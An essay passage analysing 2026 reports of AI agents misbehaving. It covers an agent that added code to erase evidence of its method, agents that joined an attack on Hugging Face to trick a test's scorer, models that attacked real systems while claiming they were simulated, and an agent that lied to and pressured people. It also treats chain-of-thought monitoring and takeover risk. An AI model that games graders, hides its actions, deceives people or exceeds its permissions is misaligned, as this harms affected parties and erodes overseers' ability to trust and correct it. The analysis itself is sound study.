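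Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes two cases from the report. An Anthropic agent cheated despite instructions not to cheat or use workarounds. An OpenAI agent ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to erase evidence of how it had reached its result. The second case is more informative, because an agent has little reason to hide a method unless it expects somebody to object.

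Anthropic also looked for signs of this kind of knowledge inside a model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicates it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This is more direct evidence of the fourth failure than the test scores, but it still depends on what the internal signal stands for. A signal that researchers read as "I am breaking a rule" might mean only "this situation involves a rule", since a signal with either meaning would be active during the same actions.

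The newest models do better on some of these measures. OpenAI tested whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks.

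OpenAI warns that the absence of observed failures does not prove that a model is reliable everywhere, partly because models can often detect when they are being tested. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before it acts. If the monitors relied partly on that reasoning, some of the drop in flags could reflect better concealment or terser reasoning. Even so, the fall from 48 per cent to zero is large, and developers can evidently change this behaviour, at least in situations they have thought to test.

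### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research studied records from about 1,300 agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. In their chains of thought, these agents most often said they joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

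Many of the agents tried to make a false solution look honest, which they could hardly have done without being able to tell the two apart, so a wrongly learned concept of the task is an unlikely explanation. They were instead wrong about the scorer, which they expected to reject obvious cheating. Greenblatt adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

Four incidents at Anthropic are harder to interpret. Its models gained access to real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In July the company described the three incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. In September it revised that judgement, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude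 believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

The revision is based mostly on experiments with the record of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the record and gave it clearer signs that its surroundings were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but carried on much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the rest of the task, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answer.

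Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned with a bias towards continuing and had been reckless about the harm it might cause. This makes it harder to distinguish a false belief from a concept that a model understands but does not pursue. If Mythos 5 sincerely believed that its surroundings were simulated, it had no reason to think it was hurting anyone. But if it believed this because doing so let it finish the exercise, then pursuing the task had distorted its beliefs about the world. Reality usually corrects false beliefs, as a defender of MIRI argued, but it may not correct one that helps a model finish its task.

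Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have made a simpler mistake about what its instructions allowed, and to have made it worse by failing to check. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, which supports this interpretation.

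None of these incidents is a clear case of a changed ontology. The talk of simulations recalls AIXI-atomic and its enormous computer, but unlike AIXI-atomic, which could not represent the truth, the Claude models could represent both a real network and a simulated one. They picked the wrong one or gave too little weight to the difference.

Anthropic also recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. We therefore can't tell from this test whether they would have stopped in a real environment.

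### Rewarding the score

In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave a series of public lectures in Toronto at the invitation of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Christiano helped invent the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he and Hinton called the method a temporary fix because it rewards an AI for high scores and doesn't teach it to help people. As AI systems become more complex, they are learning to game the grading.

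Christiano's example was a Claude agent in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, separate from the four incidents Anthropic had assessed. When people stood in the way of its task, the agent lied to them and tried to pressure them. To deceive them, it had to predict what they would object to, so it understood them quite well. This doesn't show whether it also understood what the people who set the task wanted.

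He thought there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals when people can no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible.

Christiano's account of training combines two of the four failures. The score is a poor definition of what people want, and a model that can tell the two apart learns to pursue the score. This account fits the agents that studied their scorer at Hugging Face very well. It also fits another result in Anthropic's system card, which reports that the model's awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in ordinary use.

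The main alternative is that these agents are confused or too persistent. On this view, an agent is trying to do what the user asked but puts too much weight on finishing, and keeps going when a sensible person would stop. GPT-5 cheated far less when it could hand a task to a human, which supports this view. So does Anthropic's finding that its models pursued only the exercises they had been given, did not try to hide what they had done, and sometimes tried to stop. METR and Redwood named the main model behind the Hugging Face attack the "highly-persistent internal model".

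Persistence explains why an agent doesn't stop, but not why it would fake a result. An over-persistent worker with an order for a thousand paperclips might steal wire to finish it, but the customer would still get paperclips. Opus 4.7, which attacked a company it assumed was part of the exercise, resembles this worker. A worker who cared only about passing inspection might deliver a thousand objects that fooled the inspector. The agents that tried to trick the scorer are closer to this case. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving agents an easy way to stop and full credit for an honest report of failure. Any cheating that remained would be hard to explain by persistence.

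Anthropic couldn't find a single cause of the behaviour. It found examples of biased reasoning in its training runs, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training did not directly reward such reasoning. Adding more training aimed at good behaviour reduced the bias on a separate test. This counts against the idea that training on scores must make every such failing worse, though biased reasoning and gaming a scorer may have different causes.

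The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents like these systematically and investigate the most serious ones, asking what motives drove the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives. Christiano expects fixes for reward hacking and better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).
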